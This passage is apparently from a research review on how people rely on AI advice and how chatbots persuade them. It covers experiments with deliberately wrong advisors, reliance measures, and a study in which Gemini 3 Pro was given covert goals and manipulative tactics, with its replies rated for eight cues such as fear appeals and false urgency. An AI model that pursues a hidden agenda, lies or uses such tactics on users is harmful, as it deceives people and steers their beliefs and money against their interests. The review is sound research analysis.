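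A person in this position has to rely on her general impression of AI systems. If she thinks the AI is 75% likely to be right, and she would be right 40% of the time on her own, she should use its answer, which under the payment rule is also better than declining. The confidence ratings suggest that many participants thought something like this. If so, their behaviour was sensible given what they believed, even though the belief was false.

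The belief may have been reasonable. The researchers put the same questions to three more widely used systems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed to identify the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often answered the other questions correctly. For example, all three correctly said that a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* wears her hair in milkmaid braids. People who had used such systems would have had some reason to expect a correct answer.

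Some evidence suggests that people were also careless. They relied on the AI less when mistakes cost money, so at least some must have had doubts they could act on. But it isn't unreasonable to spend little effort on film trivia when nothing depends on it. The low accuracy with AI also means that some people gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. They may have been unsure of their own answers, though, and the researchers did not record a first answer that could show how sure they were.

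The experiments therefore give strong evidence that wrong answers from an AI system lead people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have answered correctly or said they didn't know. They don't show that people followed the system against their better judgement. To test this, researchers could tell half of the participants that the system usually gets such questions wrong, or ask everyone beforehand how accurate they expect it to be. They would still need a standard for how much people should rely on the system, given what they believe about its accuracy.

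The experiments also had no group that received correct advice, so we can't calculate the break-even point, which is how often the AI would have to be right for its advice to raise the number of correct answers. It might be quite low, because people knew so few of the answers. An advisor can do a lot of damage when it is wrong and still be useful overall. For example, if correct advice had raised accuracy to 90% in the unpaid version of the fourth experiment, the break-even point would have been only about 22%.

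In *Thinking—fast, slow, and artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) also varied an AI system's accuracy without telling participants, so their results raise the same question about what participants could reasonably have believed. Marcoccia and colleagues report that people in that study who consulted the system when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and that neither payment nor time pressure eliminated this pattern, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer.

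### Advisors that are wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some participants the chance to discover that their advisor was unreliable. Psychology students first answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot built on GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered each one again.

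Over the first four conversations, the chatbot built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the last conversation, it always argued against the student's own answer. The instructions warned students that the chatbot might not always be correct.

In the first experiment, the 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, 95% of those whose chatbot had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those whose chatbot had been right half the time and 61% of those whose chatbot had always been wrong. The students had felt very unsure about these questions, so some would probably have switched anyway, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have done so by chance.

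This experiment also shows how an average can hide the effect of wrong advice. The chatbot was right in about half of the last conversations, and it persuaded students 79% of the time. The share of correct answers fell only from 51% to 47%, because the chatbot corrected nearly as many students as it misled.

In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but received no feedback. The chatbot's past accuracy made no difference to how persuasive it was. In the last conversation, it persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right before and 89% if it had always been wrong.

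The third experiment, with 420 students, was a stricter test. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and half saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The last question was always one the student had originally answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

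| | Conversation, always right before | Conversation, always wrong before | Hint, always right before | Hint, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded 48% of students to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38% for the other chatbot. That difference could be due to chance, so students did not necessarily trust the bad chatbot more. They apparently couldn't tell the two apart well enough to rely less on the bad one.

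Far fewer students followed their advisor after learning that it had been wrong. This supports the more charitable reading of the film experiments, that much of the harm without feedback seems to come from people not knowing how reliable the advisor is, rather than being unable to resist it. But 21% of the students still gave up a correct answer after seeing the chatbot fail four times.

Feedback also made a good advisor's mistakes more harmful. After students learned that the chatbot had answered four questions correctly, it talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% when they didn't know its record. A good advisor makes fewer mistakes than a poor one, but once people learn that it is usually right, each mistake is more likely to mislead them. The break-even calculation for the fund study doesn't include this effect.

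None of these three experiments had a group that answered twice without advice, so we can't say exactly how many students would have switched on their own. In the third experiment, probably few would have, because students were nearly certain of their original answer and only 6% switched in the group with feedback and consistently bad hints. We don't need the exact number to compare conversations with hints. Among students without feedback whose advisor had always been wrong, 48% switched after a conversation and 16% after a hint. The extra persuasion must come from something in the conversation, such as the chatbot's arguments or the time spent talking.

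In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the AI system with human advisors. People followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human advisors' advice 65% of the time. A good track record also increased trust in the AI more than in the human advisors.

### Real mistakes, shown or hidden

A chatbot told to argue for a wrong answer may make different mistakes from an ordinary AI system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) instead used real mistakes by a medical AI model and varied whether clinicians saw them (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*).

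The 259 clinicians, mostly physicians, each read nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each condition.

Every clinician judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one of two groups. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction. The message also replaced a few correct predictions (about 11% of those hidden), because a real system couldn't identify its own mistakes perfectly.

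The table covers only treatment decisions for which the researchers had marked the model's prediction for hiding, nearly all of them mistakes.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Accuracy was 12 percentage points lower with wrong predictions than without AI, and 5 points higher when those predictions were hidden than when they were shown. Only the 5-point difference, between the last two columns, comes from random assignment. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness, practice or a different mix of patients could explain part of the difference from the first column. The researchers' significance tests all compare the AI groups with that column, not with each other.

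The most reliable finding is probably that clinicians who saw the wrong predictions gave 55% of the treatments that patients didn't need, compared with 41% for clinicians who didn't see them. We'd expect this if some clinicians treated a condition because the model wrongly rated it as likely.

Jabbour and colleagues emphasise a different result, the rise in missed treatments when the model deferred. They suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. This is possible, but clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed just as many treatments. The wrong predictions could explain the rise in one group and the deferrals the rise in the other, or clinicians in both groups may have missed more treatments in later cases.

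A third group that judged all nine cases without AI would help separate these explanations. If its rate of missed treatments also rose to about 42% in the last six cases, case order alone could explain the increase. If the rate stayed near 31%, the message that the model was deferring would itself have made clinicians' decisions worse. Studies that estimate the benefit of hiding an AI system's mistakes often assume that people will then decide as they would without AI, and this experiment gives a reason to test that assumption.

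## Telling sensible reliance from over-reliance

Following an advisor that is usually right can be the best policy and still lead to some bad choices. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and knows that her chatbot is right 95% of the time. If nothing tells her which of its answers are wrong, she should follow all of them. She will then choose badly about five times in 100 decisions. A study will count all five in its harmful-decision rate, even though her reasoning was sound.

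Many researchers still define over-reliance by whether the advice turned out to be wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of chatbots for information search, defines it as accepting incorrect AI predictions, and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) similarly write that people need to follow an AI system's recommendations if and only if they are correct.

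Fok and Weld (2023) call this outcome-graded reliance in *In Search of Verifiability*. They object that nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known. By this standard, seeing the best doctor in the world was a mistake if the treatment happened to fail. Or suppose a bank receives two loan applications with identical details, and an AI system predicts that both borrowers will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, the bank was right by this standard to follow the AI in the first case and wrong in the second, though it had no way to tell them apart.

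Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which a person relies on an AI appropriately if she follows its advice whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. Over-reliance means following the advice more than the available information justifies. A bad choice harms her just as much under either standard, but the remedy depends on why she made it. If she had good reasons to follow the wrong advice, she needs a better advisor or better information about this one, but if she overlooked signs that the advice was wrong, she needs help noticing them.

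### An ideal decision-maker for comparison

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a calculation. A person makes her own choice, sees the AI's recommendation and then chooses between the two. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. Cases where the two agree don't count, because her final choice would be the same either way.

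The calculation has five parts:

1. **The payoff** is a rule that scores each choice, such as one point for a right answer or the money that the person earns.
2. **The information** is everything she can see when she decides, including the details of the case, her own first choice and the AI's recommendation.
3. **The ideal score** is what a perfectly rational decision-maker would earn on average with the same information. This ideal decision-maker doesn't know the answers, but does know how often the person and the AI are right in cases that look like this one, and picks the better bet each time.
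4. **The ideal score at her reliance level** is what the same decision-maker would earn if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as she did, while still picking the best cases in which to do so.
5. **The actual score** is what she earned.

Two subtractions then divide her total loss:

loss from the wrong amount of reliance = ideal score − ideal score at her reliance level

loss from failing to tell good advice from bad = ideal score at her reliance level − actual score

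Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources, which is the ideal score minus the score from always following whichever source is better on average.

They measure losses in payoffs because a person's reliance level can be far from the ideal without lowering her payoff. If she and the AI are both just guessing, for example, her score is the same at every reliance level.

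### A hundred decisions

Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and earns a point for each right one. She is right in 60 on her own, the AI is right in 80, and both are right in 50. That leaves 10 cases where only she is right, 30 where only the AI is right, and 10 where both are wrong. They disagree in 40 cases, and the AI is right in 30 of those.

If the information shows who is right in every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 30 cases, keeps the person's answer in 10 and scores 90. The decision-maker cannot earn the other 10 points because both recommendations are wrong in those cases.

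The real person follows the AI in 20 of the 40 disagreements, picked at random. On average the AI is right in 15 of those 20, and she is right in 5 of the other 20, so she scores 50 + 15 + 5 = 70. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 20 times would choose 20 cases where it is right. Her own answer would be right in 10 of the remaining 20, for a score of 50 + 20 + 10 = 80. The real person loses 10 points by following the AI too rarely and another 10 by following it in the wrong cases.

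Now suppose that every disagreement looks the same, and people know only that the AI is right in three out of four. The best policy is to follow it every time, which scores 80. An ideal decision-maker who can follow it only 20 times can't pick out the cases where the AI is right, and scores 70, the same as the person. The person's choices haven't changed, but her entire loss of 10 points now comes from following the AI too rarely.

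The information usually lies between these extremes. In the middle row of the table, the disagreements fall into two recognisable groups. The AI is right in 27 of the 30 cases in one group and 3 of the 10 in the other.

| What the information shows | Ideal score | Ideal score at her reliance level | Actual score | Loss from the amount of reliance | Loss from failing to tell advice apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
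| Who is right in each case | 90 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Two groups of cases | 84 | 76 | 70 | 8 | 6 |
| Nothing | 80 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 |

In the bottom row, always following the AI is the ideal policy, so combining the two sources cannot improve on it. Guo and colleagues' ratios would divide by zero there, so researchers have to report the losses in points.

The ideal decision-maker in the bottom row also gives up a right answer for a wrong one 10 times. All 10 count as over-reliance under the outcome-graded standard, but none do under the strategy-graded standard.

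The outcome-graded standard can even mislead researchers. If the person in the bottom row followed the AI in a random 36 of the 40 disagreements, she would on average accept wrong advice 9 times and reject right advice 3 times. Over-reliance would look like her main problem, but she scores 78 and could score 80 by following the AI every time. Guo and colleagues see this contradiction in earlier research. People with an AI system often do worse than the system alone, which suggests that they should follow it more, yet researchers attribute most of the losses to people accepting its mistakes.

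### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three experiments with older AI systems. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers didn't improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but this explained very little of the gap between their results and the ideal. Most of the gap came from following the AI in the wrong cases, so a general warning to trust it less would probably not have helped much.

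In the second experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's prediction lost less by relying on it too much or too little, but slightly more by failing to tell good advice from bad. In the third, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the people's answers.

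The ideal score is hard to estimate because no two hotel reviews are the same, so researchers can't count how often the AI is right about identical ones. For their main results, Guo and colleagues calculate the score as if the ideal decision-maker had known the outcomes in the data in advance. This pushes the ideal towards the top row of the table and may count people as having missed signs that weren't there. As a check, the researchers also grouped similar cases, which makes the ideal decision-maker less informed than it should be, and they report that their conclusions held. A study that uses the framework should publish both versions, since the true ideal lies between them.

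### Two before-and-after measures

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two simpler measures, which require only a first answer, the advice and a final answer:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

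In Kopka and colleagues' trial, people who saw correct advice from the app Ada corrected 63 of 170 wrong first answers, a relative AI reliance of 37%.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, who each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and judged again. About half of them also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.

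| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer after wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |

People without explanations kept 71.9% of their right answers after wrong advice, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But these people also kept 70.4% of their wrong answers after right advice, so there is almost no evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong. People with explanations followed right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.6%. That gap of about 8 points is larger than the 1.5 points without explanations, but each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the improvement could easily be chance.

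Researchers have to read the two measures together, because anything that makes people follow advice more often will raise the first and lower the second. For instance, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led people to correct more of their wrong answers than explanations without examples did, but people who saw examples also kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation.

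A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, and the paper warns against reading the higher score as better judgement. If an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases and people follow it 4 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, they gain three good decisions and lose one, so their score improves.

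Averaging the two measures can also hide a difference in how many decisions people get right. In the example of 100 decisions, the person who follows the AI at random in half of the disagreements scores 50% on both measures and makes 70 right decisions. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% and 0%, which gives the same average, but makes 80 right decisions.

Like the weight of advice, the two measures leave out cases where the person's first answer and the advice agree, so they miss a chatbot that reassures someone about a bad choice. They also count all mistakes equally, whether they cost a penny or a thousand pounds.

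These measures also don't account for what people had reason to believe. The AI in the hotel experiment was correct on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was correct on exactly half of those in the experiment. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants were right about 55% of the time without advice, so someone who had learned the 86% figure would have been sensible to follow the AI every time. Her relative self-reliance would then have been zero.

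### What people knew about the advisor

The ideal score depends on what the ideal decision-maker knows, and participants often know much less. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best one.

Participants may lack information that seems minor. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate and that each mistake costs them 50 cents, but they don't know how often flights run late. They also see the AI's confidence, which we ignore here for simplicity.

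Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a particular flight will be late. If half of all flights run late, the chance of a delay is 80% and the participant shouldn't book. But if only 10 flights in 100 run late, the AI will flag 8 of those and 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Of the 26 flagged flights, 8 (31%) will be late, so the participant should book despite the warning. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't work out which decision is better.

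Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which claimed to find shortcomings in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one group enough information. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice often have the same problem, because the researchers conceal how unreliable the advisor is.

Meeting this requirement may make an experiment less like ordinary use, because people who use chatbots at home rarely know how accurate the chatbots are. But researchers can ask participants how often they expect the advisor to be right and calculate the ideal score twice, once with the true accuracy and once with the accuracy each person expected. Suppose that no cue distinguishes the 40 disagreements in the earlier example, and the person believes that the AI is right in only 40% of them. She will sensibly keep her own answer every time and score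 60 instead of 80, losing all 20 points because of her false belief.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss. People can hold a false belief about the AI, misread what it shows them, draw the wrong conclusion from that, or fail to choose the best option given what they believe. Researchers need separate questions to find out which happened.

The fund study by Greubel and colleagues meets the requirement better than most, because investors saw the fees and could use them to work out which fund was better. It also shows how Guo and colleagues' framework would apply to a chatbot. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund, and a chatbot that promotes a fund at random is right half the time. The investor and the chatbot would therefore both be wrong in about 18% of cases, so an ideal decision-maker limited to their two choices would be right in about 82%.

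Investors who talked to the neutrally presented chatbot chose the better fund about 61% of the time, averaged over good and bad advice. That is 21 points below the ideal and about 3 points below the rate for investors without advice. We can't divide the 21 points into the two kinds of loss without knowing investors' first choices. The ideal is also too low for this task, since anyone who did the arithmetic could be right every time.

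Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people tell good advice from bad only if people can use them to check the answer. For instance, if an AI says there is a way through a maze and draws the path, a person can trace it to check. In their review of studies covering 29 tasks, explanations allowed such a check in five, and in all five people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. None of the other 24 gave clear evidence that explanations had this benefit. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed a check, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two groups. If they are right, a chatbot that shows how it compared two funds' fees should be safer than one that only sounds convincing, provided people check the sums.

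### Choices without an agreed payoff

Guo and colleagues' calculation starts with a payoff, but many questions people ask chatbots don't have an obvious one. Someone who wonders whether to leave her job may care about money, security and her colleagues, and there is no correct answer to check her decision against. According to *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), research on how people rely on language models has mostly used objective questions, such as facts or law school admission problems.

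Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why the usual measures work badly for chatbots even when there is a right answer. Influence builds up over many messages, so there may be no single moment when a person accepts or rejects advice. A reply can be partly right and partly wrong, or contain arguments for both options. If a person accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, it isn't clear whether that counts as reliance.

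For such cases, they propose looking at what happens to the person, days or weeks later if necessary. If she relied on the chatbot and didn't get the outcome she wanted, they would call it over-reliance. This definition has the same problem as the case of the unlucky patient with the excellent doctor. Someone who takes a job on a chatbot's advice and loses it when the company fails would count as having over-relied, even if the job was the best choice given everything she and the chatbot could have known. The definition also doesn't depend on whether she would have done better without the advice. Comparing later outcomes with those of an unassisted control group can show whether chatbots help people reach their goals, but not whether anyone trusted a chatbot too much.

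Researchers can also judge advice against requirements instead of a single correct answer. There may be hundreds of good meal plans for someone with a nut allergy, for example, but a plan that contains nuts isn't one of them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) gave each participant one chatbot response that met all the constraints of the task and two that each broke one. Researchers can then see whether people notice the violations. A person who misses one may still have had a good reason not to check, if chatbots rarely make such mistakes and little depends on the result. But someone with a nut allergy should check even if mistakes are rare.

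Researchers can also watch how people use a chatbot. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links people's behaviour during a conversation to measurements of their over-reliance and identifies five patterns. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions. Such records can show whether a person looked for signs that the advice was wrong, but researchers still need to know whether looking was worth the effort.

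When the choice is personal, researchers can ask the person what she wants before she talks to the chatbot, such as how much salary she would give up for a more secure job, and base the payoff on her answers. Those answers will be rough, so researchers should repeat the calculation with somewhat different values. If one job always comes out ahead, they can treat it as the better choice for her and ask whether she had good reason to follow the chatbot's advice against it. If the ranking keeps changing, they have no basis for calling her choice harmful.

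## Separating persuasion and manipulation from ordinary advice

Suppose an investor in the fund study invests 45 units, talks to the chatbot and picks provider B, which is the worse one for her. The chatbot might have told her to choose B, and she took its word. It might have mentioned B's low management fee but left out the high order fee, or falsely said that B has no order fee. It might have warned her that she had to decide at once. If she had instead been planning to invest 100 units and hadn't compared the fees, a new fact could have given her a good reason to choose B. The harmful-decision rate is based on people's final choices, and all of these influences can lead to the choice of B.

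The route matters because different routes need different remedies. A fact-checker could catch the false statement about the order fee but not the omission. Training a model to avoid false urgency would not help an investor who simply trusted its recommendation.

To separate the routes, researchers change one feature of the advisor at random and keep the rest the same.

| What researchers vary | What they keep the same | What a difference shows |
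|---|---|---|
| The advisor's goal | The model, the topic and the permitted tactics | The effect of having that option to promote |
| The permitted tactics | The model, the topic and the goal | What the extra tactics add |
| The truth of its claims | The model, the goal and the style of argument | What false claims add to true ones |

Greubel and colleagues varied the chatbot's goal by randomly choosing which fund it promoted. To vary the tactics instead, Sabour and colleagues gave one of their two directed advisors a list of psychological techniques, but the list made almost no difference.

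In practice, it is hard to change only one feature. Jones and colleagues instructed their chatbot to win students over to an assigned answer, build rapport and keep each message under 300 characters. They also allowed it to lie. These instructions stayed the same whether the assigned answer was right or wrong, but a chatbot with the right answer has little need to lie, so switching the answer probably changed the tactics too. Forbidding half of the chatbots with a wrong answer from lying would show how much the lies contributed.

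### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

Akbulut and colleagues varied the tactics on a much larger scale. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

The researchers randomly split participants into three groups of roughly equal size. The first group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy, and instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone. The second group talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, which the researchers call explicit steering. The third group had no chatbot and turned over six information cards that favoured one side. In the UK, for example, some participants read six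 arguments for ending a tax break for private schools, and others read six against it. In the finance studies, three cards contained praise for one fund and three contained criticism of the other.

The researchers mention a ban on deception only for the chatbot without tactics, so the two chatbots may have differed in honesty as well as in tactics.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the person started on the opposite side of the 0–100 scale from the chatbot or cards and crossed the midpoint. A move from 45 to 55 is therefore a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 isn't. They counted a belief as strengthened if the person started on the same side as the chatbot or cards, or exactly at 50, and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

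The table shows the share of people who flipped, calculated from the published counts, and the odds ratios relative to the cards. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
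| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |

With explicit steering, the share of people the chatbot flipped was about 18 percentage points higher than with the cards on policy, 30 points higher on finance and 9 points higher on health. On finance, the chatbot also strengthened more beliefs than the cards did, with shares of 42% for the goal-only chatbot and 49% for the one that also had tactics, compared with 17% for the cards. On health, the goal-only chatbot strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (50% compared with 58%).

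These figures measure how much a conversation added to the effect of one-sided information, not how far the chatbots moved people from where they would otherwise have ended up.

### From beliefs to actions

Each participant also had two chances to act. The odds ratios in this table compare explicit steering with the cards.

| Action | Cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
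| Sign a petition (policy) | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Donate part of a bonus to a campaign (policy) | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Ask to see a financial advisor | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Invest an extra bonus (finance) | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Ask to see a health advisor | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Give up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

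The chatbots had a statistically clear effect on only two of the six actions, signing the petition and investing the bonus. The effects on actions were also much smaller than the effects on beliefs.

Akbulut and colleagues use influence as a proxy for harm, but influencing people to take some of these actions may not harm them. Asking to see a professional would probably protect a person from bad advice. Investing the bonus may also have been a good bet on the terms that participants saw. In the US, an extra dollar could double, stay the same or lose half its value. If doubling and halving were the only outcomes and equally likely, investing the dollar would return $1.25 on average. The researchers explained at the end that no investment had taken place. The measure also records whether people invest money in their own plan, which could favour either fund.

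The researchers also found large differences between countries, mostly between India and the other two. For example, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool all three groups, including people who saw only cards. If people in one country sign more petitions whatever they have just read, the pooled figures will differ even if the chatbot has the same effect everywhere. To find out whether the chatbot influences people more in one country, researchers would have to compare the difference between the chatbot and card groups across countries.

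### How often the model used manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity as the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. The cues were:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or maligning an outside group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
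- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

With explicit steering, 30.3% of replies in the policy conversations contained a cue, compared with 8.8% without it. Even the lower rate matters, because each person received at least five replies. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one, and at 30.3%, 84% would. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both estimates.

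The extra cues made little difference to the outcomes. The researchers compared the two chatbots on four outcomes in each of three subjects and found a significant difference in only three of the 12 comparisons. The chatbot with tactics strengthened more beliefs about finance and health, and flipped more beliefs about health. The chatbots did not differ significantly in their effect on any of the six actions.

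However, the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. Those conversations give the most direct evidence of a gap between propensity and efficacy, since cues were more than three times as common with explicit steering but none of the four outcomes changed detectably. The results do not rule out a moderate effect. Flipped beliefs on policy were about 3 percentage points more common with explicit steering, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 points fewer to 10 points more.

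The distinction also matters when outsiders test a model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused on the most extreme topics. Their test measures whether a model will attempt to persuade, but not whether the attempt would change anyone's mind.

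### Checking the AI judge

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model, rather than human readers, to label the thousands of replies, and gave it written examples of each cue.

They first checked the judge on clear examples labelled by two to five outside experts, and it agreed with the experts on 94.8% of them. Of the replies it flagged, 92.8% contained the cue (precision), and it found 93.8% of the replies that contained it (recall).

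They then tested the judge on harder cases, taking up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. This set contained many borderline replies and no obviously clean ones. Two people labelled each reply, and against their labels the judge had an accuracy of only 57.3% and a precision of 69.9%.

Some of the disagreement arises because the cues are ambiguous. For example, a warning that facial recognition could lead to innocent people being jailed can be an appeal to fear or useful information, depending on whether it exaggerates the danger. When experts labelled a small number of the hard cases, they agreed with the judge slightly more than with ordinary readers. Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary readers. The researchers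 take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable standard than ordinary readers. But 0.15 is very weak agreement, so it would be risky to treat the judge's verdict on a borderline reply as correct.

Errors of this kind affect the two rates differently. Suppose the judge catches every real cue but also flags 4% of clean replies. The true rates would then be about 27.4% with explicit steering and 5.0% without it. The gap would still be large, but almost half of the cues counted without explicit steering would be false alarms.

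The human studies also had no neutral chatbot to show how many cues the judge finds when a model isn't trying to persuade anyone. The researchers included one in simulations where a language model played the participant. The judge flagged 1.9% of replies from the neutral model, 22.3% from a model with a hidden goal and 64.5% from one with explicit steering. The last two rates are more than twice those in conversations with real people, so the simulations are a poor guide to how often people would meet such tactics. They do suggest that a hidden goal alone makes manipulative cues more common.

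### Why cues and outcomes can mislead

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether people changed their minds more often in conversations that contained particular cues. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while maligning an outside group and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs.

The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the individual cues, which the model chose as the conversation went on. The results therefore don't show that fear puts people off or that blaming outsiders wins them over. For example, the model may use fear when somebody is already resisting.

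An invented example shows how this could produce a negative correlation. Suppose appeals to fear have no effect. Of 100 people, 50 are open-minded and 50 are stubborn, and 60% of the open-minded people flip, compared with 20% of the stubborn ones. The model appeals to fear with 10 of the open-minded people and 40 of the stubborn ones.

| | Open-minded people | Stubborn people | Total who flip |
|---|---|---|---|
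| Fear used | 10, of whom 6 flip | 40, of whom 8 flip | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Fear not used | 40, of whom 24 flip | 10, of whom 2 flip | 26 of 50 (52%) |

Fear appears to cut the flip rate almost in half, although it changed nobody's mind. The topic can also create a false correlation between a tactic and changed minds. If blaming an outside group is easier on a subject where people hold weak opinions, that tactic will look effective whether or not it works. The researchers tested many correlations without correcting for how many they tested, so a few may be due to chance.

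To measure the effect of fear, researchers would have to randomise it, for instance by giving two chatbots the same goal and allowing only one to appeal to fear. They would also have to check that the other chatbot didn't appeal to guilt more often instead.

### When the cards are persuasive

The health results show how much an odds ratio depends on the comparison group. Explicit steering flipped 55% of people on health and 49% on policy, yet the odds ratio was lower on health (1.42 compared with 2.10) because the health cards flipped 46% of people and the policy cards only 31%. If the health cards had also flipped only 31%, the odds ratio on health would have been about 2.7, and the chatbot would have looked more influential on health than on policy.

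Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. One "reviewer" of the fast sleep tablet reported being "out cold in 15 minutes", which may be more memorable than an analyst's comment about a fund. Another possibility is that the cards weren't especially persuasive, and people were easy to sway because they had weak views about two supplements they had never heard of.

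People also found the chatbot less helpful on health. Without explicit steering, they rated it 2.71 out of 5, compared with 3.90 on finance and 4.25 on policy, and found it repetitive. The researchers think safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. With tactics, the rating rose to 3.16, and people also found it more knowledgeable. The extra flips could come from a more engaging conversation as well as from manipulation.

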